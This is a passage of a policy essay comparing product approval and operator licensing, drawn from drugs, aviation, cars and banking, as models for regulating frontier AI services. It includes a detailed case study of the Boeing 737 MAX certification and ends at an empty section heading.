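# Operating licences and product approvals as ways to govern AI that keeps changing

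## What is the difference between approving a product and licensing an operator?

Many governments forbid certain risky activities until a public authority gives permission. Depending on the field, the authority either approves a product, such as a medicine, car model or aircraft design, or licenses an organisation, such as an airline or bank, which keeps its licence only while it meets its duties. Proposals to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have drawn on both approaches. The choice is harder for AI than for most products because developers may change an AI service from week to week.

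Commercial aviation requires both kinds of permission. Before a scheduled passenger flight between two American cities can leave the gate, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must have issued at least five certificates. All five appear in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, part of the federal aviation statute.

- The type certificate covers the design. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must find that the aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the minimum safety standards.
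- The production certificate covers the factory. It allows a manufacturer to build duplicates of the approved design, once the FAA finds that the duplicates will conform to it.
- The airworthiness certificate covers the individual aircraft at the gate. The FAA must find that this machine matches its type certificate and, after an inspection, that it is in condition for safe operation.
- The pilot's licence, which American law calls an airman certificate, covers a person. The holder must be qualified for the job and physically able to do it, and the certificate can carry terms about periodic examinations.
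- The air operator certificate, or "air carrier certificate" in US law, covers the airline. The U.S. Code requires a finding that the company "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely".

Airports also need certificates if they serve airliners with 31 or more seats, and the statutory test for them has the same wording as the test for airlines.

The type certificate is a product approval, which gives permission to sell or use a specific design after a regulator or its delegate has judged evidence about that design. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), defines an aircraft's type design as its drawings and specifications, its dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes, and any other data an inspector needs to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison. The regulator studies the original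 closely, and much of the work after that is checking copies against it.

The airline's certificate is an operating licence, which permits a named organisation to carry on an activity only while it meets continuing duties and accepts inspection. The eCFR's *Applicability* requires the airline to have operations specifications, a document that sets out the kinds of flying it may do, where it may do each, and the procedures for each class and size of aircraft. It also requires the airline to run a safety management system, with documented procedures for finding hazards, reducing risks, checking results and assigning responsibility.

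A single type certificate covers an aircraft design no matter how many airlines fly it, while a single air carrier certificate covers an airline's public passenger flights whatever the class or size of its aircraft. An airline that replaces half its fleet therefore keeps its certificate, but its operations specifications must cover the new aircraft.

### Five questions for comparing regimes

Permissions go by many names, and the name is a poor guide to how a regime works. Five questions separate regimes more reliably:

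1. What does the permission cover?
2. What triggers the duty to obtain it?
3. What evidence must the applicant supply?
4. What happens when something changes?
5. How can the regulator withdraw the permission?

The table gives short answers for medicines in the United States, cars in the European Union, airlines in the United States and banks in the euro area.

| | Drugs (US) | Cars (EU) | Airlines (US) | Banks (euro area) |
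|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One medicine | One vehicle type | One company's commercial flying | One company's banking business |
| Trigger | Entry into interstate commerce | Sale, registration or entry into service | Operating as an air carrier | Starting a banking business |
| Evidence | Reports of safety investigations | Inspections and tests of the type | The company's equipment and ability | Capital, plans, managers and shareholders |
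| Change | Prior approval, notice or annual report | Revision, extension or new approval | New authorisation for new areas | Approval of mergers and large shareholdings |
| Withdrawal | After a hearing, or suspension for imminent hazard | Withdrawal for non-compliance, or lapse | FAA order, immediate in an emergency | When the bank no longer meets requirements |

The event that triggers a legal duty determines who escapes it. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* (2016), the duty begins when someone introduces a new drug into interstate commerce, which suits an industry that earns its money by shipping medicines. That kind of trigger fits AI less well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for governing general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time they are built, points out that a developer might never release such a model widely, and might instead use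 it privately to create intellectual property that it distributes by other means. Someone might also steal a model before its release. In both cases, a duty that began only at release would come too late. An airline's duty, by comparison, begins with the activity of operating flights, and US rules forbid a company even to advertise flights it has no authority to operate.

Of the four cases, bank licensing requires the evidence least like a product test. The European Central Bank authorises banks in the euro area, and its *Authorisations* lists four areas of assessment: the applicant's capital, its business plan and internal structure, the fitness of its managers and the suitability of its shareholders. None of these is a test of a particular loan or savings account. By contrast, a drug applicant must file full reports of the investigations into whether that one drug is safe.

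The contrast is clearest in the rules about change. An American drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about each change to the conditions in its approved application, beyond variations that the application already allows. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application) sorts most changes to the drug and its manufacture by their potential to harm the product's quality, and so its safety or effectiveness. A new sterilisation method needs approval before the company distributes the altered drug. A moderate change generally needs 30 days' notice. Embossing a code on an ordinary tablet can wait for the next annual report. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a car manufacturer must report any change in the recorded particulars of a vehicle type without delay, and the authority then decides whether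 to amend the existing approval or require an application for a new one.

Banking supervisors focus more on a bank's owners and managers than on its products. An investor needs the ECB's approval to acquire 10% or more of a bank's capital or voting rights, and a bank needs approval to merge. New members of its management body must also be assessed. Licensed banks can, in principle, perform a wide range of activities, according to the ECB's licensing guide (2019). A bank could therefore introduce a new kind of account under its existing licence, but a new director would need an assessment. A drug company would have to report a new inactive ingredient, but it could replace its entire board without affecting its product's approval, as far as the rules on changes to that approval go.

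Product approvals and operating licences do not always have different rules for withdrawal. In US aviation, one section of the U.S. Code, *49 USC 44709*, covers every certificate a flight depends on. The FAA may amend, suspend or revoke any part of a certificate if it decides after an investigation that safety and the public interest require this. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, and the appeal normally puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the Board has five days to answer.

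The procedure is the same, but the consequences differ. Suspending a type certificate affects every aircraft of that design, including those at well-run airlines. Revoking an airline's certificate stops one company from flying anything, while its competitors go on using the same aircraft. The first remedy suits a fault like a badly designed wing, which good airlines have too, and the second suits a fault like one airline's neglected maintenance, since the manufacturer's other customers have done nothing wrong.

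Drug law includes a similar emergency power. The eCFR provides for a hearing before the FDA withdraws an approval, but the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval first if the Secretary finds an imminent hazard to public health. A European car approval can also become invalid without any new fault in the car, if a new requirement becomes mandatory and the authority cannot extend the old approval to meet it.

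### Most sectors use both

Product approval and operating licence are ideal types, simplified pure cases that help with comparison but that few real regimes match exactly. The aircraft production certificate, for example, is a hybrid. It is part of product approval, because its purpose is to make sure that each new aircraft matches the approved design, but it relies on evidence about an organisation. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system, and a certificate holder may then obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing". The FAA therefore relies on its assessment of the manufacturer instead of fresh proof about each aircraft. A separate FAA explanation describes the certificate as a sign that the organisation's personnel, facilities and quality system can produce an article that conforms to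 its approved design.

Congress went further in 2003, when it added "design organization certificates" to the statutory list, effective seven years later. Issuing one would involve assessing the company that designs the aircraft, which brings an element of licensing into the part of aviation law most closely associated with approving products.

Regulators that license operators may also make decisions about particular products or transactions. An airline's operations specifications contain procedures for particular classes of aircraft, so its licence includes decisions about the aircraft it uses. The ECB licenses a bank as a whole but approves mergers one at a time.

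Each sector therefore has to settle which decisions belong to product approval and which to operator licensing. In aviation the division is fairly intuitive. An airline can open a new route without anyone repeating the structural tests on its aircraft's wings, but factory tests cannot show whether the airline trains its crews properly. Approval of the design depends on evidence that stays true wherever the aircraft flies, while the airline's licence depends on evidence that can go out of date in a month if a few experienced managers leave or the maintenance budget shrinks.

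### What "licensing" means in debates about AI

People who call for the "licensing" of AI often mean product approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a deployment scheme in which a developer would need a licence before widely deploying each new frontier model, which is much closer to a drug approval than to an airline's certificate. The proposal also considers licences for development, but it mentions the difference between the two regimes only in a footnote, which says that at either stage "one could license either the activity or the entity". Public opinion research also leans towards product approval. A January 2022 poll cited in the proposal found 52% support for a regulator that would pre-approve certain AI systems as the FDA does, but we can infer little from this about how people would view a licence for the company.

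*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for the approval of frontier AI, shows how much the word can hide. It cites three American calls for licensing as support for "approval regulation":

- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the company supported "pre-deployment risk assessments" as part of licensing requirements.
- Jason Matheny, then the head of the research organisation RAND, asked the Senate for a licensing regime with guarantees of security before deployment.
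- Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed to make licences conditional on developers maintaining programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, with power for regulators to audit the companies that apply.

Altman's request fits product approval fairly well. Matheny's is harder to classify, because a model's security depends largely on how the company guards it. The senators' framework looks mostly like an operating licence, because it sets conditions on what a developer maintains over time and has regulators audit companies. Its only requirement that clearly concerns the individual model is testing before deployment. Counting all three as support for one policy overstates how much the proposals agree.

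Recent US policy still uses "licensing" to mean approval of individual models. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order's section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The clause lists licensing alongside preclearance and applies both to models. It is less clear how the clause would apply to a licence held by a company, but such a licence would still be a condition on developing models, and a court might well treat it the same way.

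From here on, "product approval" means permission for a particular model or version, whatever its supporters call it, and "operating licence" means permission held by an organisation. "Licensing" appears on its own only where a source uses it.

### The parts of a frontier AI service

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models; each law sets its own threshold for who counts. Its customers rarely deal with a bare model. They use a service with at least five parts:

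- Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and further training changes them.
- Instructions are text that the model receives along with the user's request. The developer, or another company that builds on the model, writes them to set such things as the model's tone, its task and the subjects it should avoid.
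- Safety filters are programs, often smaller AI models, that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.
- Connected tools let the model do things outside the conversation, such as searching the web, running code, reading files or sending email.
- The computing used per answer is the amount of processing that the service spends on a request. Many models can work through a long series of intermediate steps before they reply, and on hard problems more computing often produces better answers from the same weights.

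Each of these parts can change separately. A developer can connect a model to an email account without retraining it, or loosen a filter and leave everything else as it was.

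## How does product approval work, and what evidence does it require?

New medicines and aircraft go through some of the most demanding forms of product approval. Approval depends on these products changing far less often than an AI service does.

### From the laboratory to the label

A drug's developer starts with laboratory and animal tests, which answer basic questions about safety, according to FDA's *The Drug Development Process*. Before testing the drug in people, the developer must submit an Investigational New Drug application with the animal data, manufacturing details and plans for the human studies. FDA then has 30 days to review it. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, explains that reviewers can put a trial on hold if, for example, it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. They rarely do this and more often send comments on how to improve the study.

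Trials in people usually run in three phases. The figures below come from the same guide.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find tolerable doses and acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Study side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit in a specific population and find rarer side effects | 25% to 30% |

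Multiplying the last column suggests that only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three.

Phase 2 trials are too small to show whether a drug works, so approval depends mostly on Phase 3. The FDA and the developer meet at the end of Phase 2 to discuss how to run these larger studies. Each trial follows a protocol, a written plan that sets out who can take part, what dose they receive, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse the results. The developer writes this plan in advance because a company that chose its measure of success afterwards could look through dozens of measures and report whichever happened to favour the drug.

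In its guide, the FDA tells developers to have adequate data from two large controlled trials before they apply to sell a drug. These trials compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Since 1997, US law has also let the agency accept one such trial if other evidence confirms the result.

The developer then files a New Drug Application, which must include every study, from the animal work to Phase 3, and the proposed label, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, according to Hemophilia Federation of America's *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?*. If it does, a team evaluates the research while the agency checks the label and inspects the factory. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" listing the application's problems.

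Almost every effective drug harms somebody, so reviewers have to judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. Severe nausea may be acceptable in a drug that slows a deadly cancer, but it would probably prevent approval of a treatment for mild hay fever.

The label records the outcome of that judgement. It lists the condition the drug treats, the patients it is for, the dose and the necessary warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses, and the trials behind the approval may provide little evidence of how well the drug would work for them.

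### Certifying an aircraft design

An aircraft manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules apply. The resulting list, called the certification basis, specifies particular versions of the airworthiness rules, because the FAA amends them continually. It can also include exemptions, as well as special conditions for features that the rules don't cover.

The manufacturer and the FAA must also agree on the means of compliance, the methods the manufacturer will use to show that it meets each rule. The FAA publishes acceptable methods in advisory circulars. "Issue papers" record how the two sides settle harder questions, and the FAA must close all of them before it grants a certificate. This account comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), for which experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined one certification.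 The review describes compliance as the result of a negotiation between the applicant and the regulator.

Some of the evidence comes from flying the aircraft, including deliberately stalling it. But no manufacturer can fly long enough to observe failures that should almost never happen. For those, engineers write a system safety assessment. They list the ways each function could fail, rate the consequences from minor to catastrophic, and show that the more serious a failure is, the less likely it is. In the 737 MAX's documents, a failure rated "hazardous" could have a probability of at most one in ten million.

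Once the FAA is satisfied, it issues the type certificate. The production and airworthiness certificates described earlier then help ensure that each finished aircraft matches the approved design.

Two features of this process matter a great deal for the 737 MAX. One is the changed-product rule, which covers new versions of approved aircraft. A wholly new design must meet the latest rules, but a manufacturer that alters an old design need only show that the changed areas, and any areas affected by the change, meet the rules. It can also use an older version of a rule if meeting the latest one would be impractical or would add little to safety.

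The other feature is delegation. US law allows the FAA to delegate parts of its certification work to qualified private people, and most aviation authorities do something similar. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that carried out delegated tasks, while the FAA office overseeing them had a staff of 45, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved.

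### What the two kinds of evidence share

Drug trials and flight tests look very different, but the approvals that rest on them have the same structure.

| | New drug | New aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen design | Ingredients and manufacturing process in the application | Drawings, materials and processes in the type design |
| Defined use | Condition, patients and dose on the label | Operating limits and procedures in the flight manual |
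| Pass criteria set beforehand | Trial protocol and its measures of success | Certification basis and agreed means of compliance |
| Inference from a sample | From trial patients to future patients | From test aircraft to every aircraft built to the design |

The inference in the last row makes approval worth having. Evidence from the tablets that trial patients swallowed applies to other tablets and other patients because a factory can make millions of tablets with nearly the same chemistry, and human bodies are similar enough to respond in broadly similar ways. An airframe behaves according to physical laws that engineers understand well. If a wing held a given load in the test, wings of the same design should hold it next year, provided that the factory builds them to the drawings and the airline maintains them.

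Even so, the inference has limits, and for drugs we can calculate one of them. Suppose none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular side effect. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.001. The trial therefore cannot rule out a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. That rate would mean about 1,000 cases among a million later patients, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after they go on sale.

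Ordinary use can also differ from the test, even when the product is identical. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no fault. The reviewers thought that an aircraft on its own might be merely complicated, with effects in proportion to their causes, but that an aircraft with its crew is a complex system, in which a small cause can have a very large effect.

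### Evidence that companies would not otherwise buy

Few companies would run a trial on 3,000 patients if they could sell the drug without one. The trial is expensive, it may show that the drug does not work, and a rival that skipped it could charge less. A law that requires every company to produce the evidence removes the rival's price advantage.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study prompted by proposals for an "FDA for AI", regards getting companies to study their drugs as one of the FDA's main achievements. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. According to the study, the FDA has most influence just before a product goes on sale, because the company needs its permission to earn anything from the product. The agency can still order recalls later,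 but it has much less power by then. The study also notes that the FDA analyses the data companies submit and sometimes challenges their conclusions.

The argument rests on history, and it is hard to know how much research drug companies would have done under pressure from doctors, insurers and lawsuits without the FDA. The basic incentive still seems clear, but approval mostly produces the evidence that the rules require. A company may have other safety information that it has no duty to disclose, as happened with the 737 MAX.

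### The cost of waiting, and of hurrying

The three phases of drug trials take roughly two to seven years if they run one after another. The FDA then reviews the application. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for priority drugs. Including the 60-day filing period, the review takes about a year, or about eight months for priority drugs, if the FDA meets those targets.

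Boeing applied to certify the first 737 MAX in June 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017, four years and eight months later. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives five years as an example of how long a major programme takes. Much of that time goes into designing and testing the aircraft, so not all of it is regulatory delay.

People can die while an effective medicine awaits approval. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that fund reviewers, and the FDA has accepted target dates for its decisions. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that people had lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

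Deadlines may also lead to worse decisions. Also in 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe new warnings, than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, so I would not put much weight on the size of the effect. The two results are compatible, because faster reviews could save lives overall even if reviewers make more mistakes in the final weeks.

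The fees may also weaken the FDA's independence. According to the AI Now Institute, the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which could give the industry leverage over its regulator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had certified the design less than two years before the first crash, and later investigations found that Boeing and the FAA had largely followed the established process.

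The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the design's 12th derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing therefore applied for an amended type certificate under the changed-product rule. The aircraft had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012.

The MAX had larger engines, which made it handle differently in certain conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

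MCAS originally worked only at high speeds, in conditions that airline pilots seldom meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time.

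This change should have made engineers re-examine their earlier evidence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. No one had identified how the redesign might add to the crew's workload, either.

The older assumptions now mattered much more. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a fault. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. A slower pilot would face a larger movement, up to the full 2.5 degrees after about nine seconds. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, part of which dated from the 1960s, and the reviewers found no studies to support that guidance.

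The reviewers also questioned how the safety assessment had reached the required probability of one in ten million. It multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in certain parts of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and conditions in which it flies), so a failure rate of one in 10,000 would be enough. The reviewers called this use of FAA guidance non-standard.

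Another gap in the changed-product rule was that it did not require Boeing to reassess old parts that could interfere with a new system. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected them, so Boeing did not have to reassess them, even though a faulty sensor could now set off MCAS. The reviewers recommended adding such parts to the assessment.

### What Boeing's delegated staff and the FAA knew

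Some Boeing employees had authority to do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The House committee's records show that these employees knew about several of the problems:

- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. Their notes warned that emphasising its novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised employees approved the plan.
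- In December 2015, an authorised employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble for MCAS.
- In June 2016, after a test flight, the same engineer raised a concern that MCAS kept countering the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. A meeting that month discussed both faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, and concluded that neither required a major redesign.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited the finding repeatedly in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA. No specific rule required Boeing to do so.

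The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but its knowledge was scattered. Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators "on numerous occasions" about the expanded low-speed range, and that FAA staff had seen the new version during flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the agency was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but said the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made the system's importance hard to recognise. None of the certification's 88 issue papers dealt specifically with MCAS.

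About three hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept approval of the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It issued the certificate in March. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, who had to try to resolve problems within the company before raising them with FAA experts.

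### Two crashes and a reform

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty angle-of-attack reading. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. The airline's own practices contributed. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before, and the crew of the previous flight had regained control by cutting power to the stabiliser but had not recorded this in the maintenance log. Still, one bad sensor was enough to put the aircraft in danger. Design approval cannot prevent mistakes like the airline's, but it can require a design that tolerates them.

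The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive on which procedure crews should follow, and the fleet kept flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading triggered MCAS four times, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after every other aviation authority had done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

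The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Boeing changed the software to use both sensors. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The House committee argued that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself needed repair. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but the official audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion in February 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and it attributed a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to limits in the FAA's guidance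 and procedures. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash.

Congress had already addressed both change control and delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including major changes to systems that can act without a pilot's command. It called for safety assessments of significant design changes to consider the whole aircraft, use realistic pilot response times, and be updated when the design changes again. The FAA also gained the power to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and it must now check the assumptions about human behaviour behind certain critical findings before delegating them. Large manufacturers must adopt safety management systems, as airlines already do.

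Two months after the Act, the DOT Office of Inspector General said in an audit that it was unclear whether the FAA's structure and processes could identify future high-risk problems in the work it had delegated to Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations.

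## How does an operating licence work, and what evidence does it require?

A new airline flies aircraft whose designs the FAA has already approved, so its own application has to show that the company can run flights safely. Aviation inspectors examine its maintenance and crews. Banks have to satisfy their supervisors in a similar way, but those supervisors examine loans and deposits.

### Certifying an airline

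The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* divides the certification of a large US airline into five phases, with three "gates" that an applicant can pass only after meeting a set of requirements. The first two phases deal with the application, and the last with issuing the certificate. Most of the evidence comes from the third and fourth phases.

The applicant has to name the people who will be responsible. The eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* normally requires an airline to have a full-time director of safety, director of operations, director of maintenance and chief inspector, and a chief pilot for each category of aircraft. The FAA checks their résumés and references against minimum experience requirements, according to its *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*. The airline's manual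 must list these managers by name and state their duties. If one of them leaves, the airline has 10 days to tell the FAA.

In the third phase, called design assessment, inspectors assess the design of the airline's own procedures. The FAA's *Completing the Certification Process* describes how they read the airline's documents for each process and answer a standard set of questions. They check that the process follows the rules as written and that it can find hazards and keep the risks acceptable. The FAA wants to see procedures for managing hazards and risks. It tells applicants that it is "not looking for the absence of hazards and risks", which would be impractical in aviation.

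In the fourth phase, the airline has to show that the procedures work outside the manual:

1. The airline audits itself, corrects what it finds and sends the results to the FAA.
2. The airline shows that its aircraft match their approved type design.
3. Managers and staff work through scenarios with the FAA's team in "tabletop exercises", and correct any weaknesses before the test flights.
4. Crews demonstrate an emergency evacuation and a ditching (a landing on water), where the rules require it.
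5. The airline flies proving tests, which are practice runs of its planned service without paying passengers.

The eCFR's *Aircraft proving tests* generally requires at least 50 hours of proving flights for each type of aircraft and each kind of operation. An aircraft type that no airline has yet proven needs at least 100 hours, including 10 at night. Fifty hours might be 25 two-hour flights, which is far too few to reveal a fault that causes one crash in a million flights, but enough to show whether the dispatchers, mechanics and crews follow the manual.

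If all this goes well, the FAA issues the certificate together with the operations specifications. According to the eCFR's *Contents of operations specifications*, these identify every aircraft by registration and serial number, list the airports and routes the airline may use, and set time limits for inspecting and overhauling engines and other equipment. The airline may not use an unlisted aircraft or airport. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amending operations specifications* (2014), the airline can apply for an amendment, and the FAA can impose one if safety and the public interest require it.

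The Department of Transportation, rather than the FAA, decides whether a new airline is financially fit. It usually expects the company to have enough funds to cover three months of normal operations without any revenue. The FAA will not issue its certificate until the department has granted the applicant economic authority.

### One hazard, from report to check

The safety management system that every US airline must run has four parts under the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*:

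- Safety policy sets measurable objectives and says who is accountable. One "accountable executive", who controls the airline's money and staff, must sign it.
- Safety risk management is the procedure for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and choosing ways to control them.
- Safety assurance means checking whether those controls work, through monitoring, audits, investigations and confidential reports from employees.
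- Safety promotion covers training and telling employees about hazards that affect their jobs.

The FAA's *AC 120-92D* (2024), a guide to these rules, follows a fictional company, Flyslow Aviation. A Flyslow employee reports that the tool room issued an uncalibrated tool to a technician. An uncalibrated torque wrench, for example, might leave a bolt too loose without anyone noticing.

The tool room's manager maps how tools enter and leave it to find where mistakes could happen. The manager then estimates the risk with a matrix that combines the likelihood of an accident or incident with its severity. The same mistake has happened before and technicians use the tools for critical tasks, so the manager rates the risk as moderate. This rating involves a lot of judgement. In the FAA's sample matrix, an event with major consequences is high risk if it is "frequent" but medium risk if it is "occasional".

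Managers and employee representatives then agree to audit the software that tracks the tools, check expiry dates at the start of each shift, put up signs and raise the subject at staff meetings. Before introducing these controls, the company has to judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. The FAA also advises companies to consider whether a new control could create new hazards.

Flyslow has set an objective of issuing 20% fewer uncalibrated tools, so it can compare the results with that target at its next safety assessment. If staff have been skipping the check at the start of the shift, the company must correct that. If they have followed the plan and uncalibrated tools still reach technicians, the plan was inadequate and the company starts the risk analysis again. The company must keep a record of the analysis for as long as it relies on the controls.

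Airlines must use the same procedure when they change something themselves. The FAA's guide applies it to any revision of a system that affects aviation safety, including an update to a manual. A new name on an organisation chart may need only a tick to record that nobody found a hazard, while a new fleet could require changes to pilot training, schedules and rest periods. The airline can usually decide for itself and show its records later, unless the change affects the operations specifications or another item that needs FAA approval.

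This arrangement lets an airline make hundreds of small changes without applying for approval each time. It also means the company judges its own risks, and an inspector who reads the file afterwards may not know about a hazard that nobody wrote down.

### From airlines to manufacturers

The FAA's rule *Safety Management Systems* (2024), which took effect that May, extended these duties to charter airlines, air tour operators and certain manufacturers, including those that hold both the type certificate and the production certificate for the same product. Congress had ordered the change for manufacturers with both certificates after the 737 MAX crashes. These manufacturers must also send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential safety reports every six months, which airlines do not have to do. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to put their safety management systems into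 operation.

Companies must also pass on hazards that another organisation is better placed to fix. In one of the FAA's examples, an airline's pilots keep noticing small problems with an aircraft's controls, and the airline reports them to the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces them to a badly calibrated tool on its production line, finds the other aircraft the tool may have affected and sends repair instructions to their operators. Neither company could easily have solved the problem alone, since the airline knew the symptoms and the manufacturer had the production records.

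It is hard to measure how much safety management systems reduce accidents. The FAA put the cost of the 2024 rule at $47.4 million a year, excluding the cost of fixing the hazards companies find, and gave no figure for the benefits. It reviewed 215 accidents among charter and commuter operators from 2015 to 2019, and judged that a safety management system could have mitigated 35 that killed or seriously injured people. Such judgements are easier to make with hindsight. One company that had adopted a system voluntarily reported a substantial fall in its main categories of risk, but the FAA described the evidence from such companies as anecdotal.

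### Chartering and examining a bank

A US bank gets its licence, called a charter, from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. It usually also needs deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The application has to include much the same information as one to the ECB, including details of the bank's capital.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has lent out $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders' stake falls to $3 million and the depositors' money is safe. A loss of $10 million would wipe out the shareholders' stake and leave the bank unable to repay all its depositors. Capital rules therefore set minimum ratios of capital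 to assets, most of which give riskier assets more weight.

A bank can also fail because it runs out of cash, even if its loans are good. The main liquidity rule, which applies to the largest banks, requires them to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals that regulators would expect in a 30-day crisis.

Examiners from the OCC, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve or a state then check the bank for as long as it operates. Most banks have a full examination every 12 or 18 months. Teams of examiners monitor the largest banks all year, and some work in the banks' offices. Examiners read loan files, board papers and internal audits, interview managers and test whether the bank follows its own policies.

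Examiners summarise their judgement in six ratings, known as CAMELS after their initials:

- Capital adequacy: could the bank absorb its likely losses?
- Asset quality: will borrowers repay?
- Management: do the directors and executives understand and control the risks?
- Earnings: does the bank make enough to stay healthy?
- Liquidity: could it meet sudden withdrawals?
- Sensitivity to market risk: how badly would changes in interest rates or prices hurt it?

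Each rating runs from 1, the best, to 5, and the bank also gets an overall rating on the same scale. The supervisors keep the ratings confidential, partly because news of a bad rating might lead depositors to withdraw their money.

### From a private warning to closure

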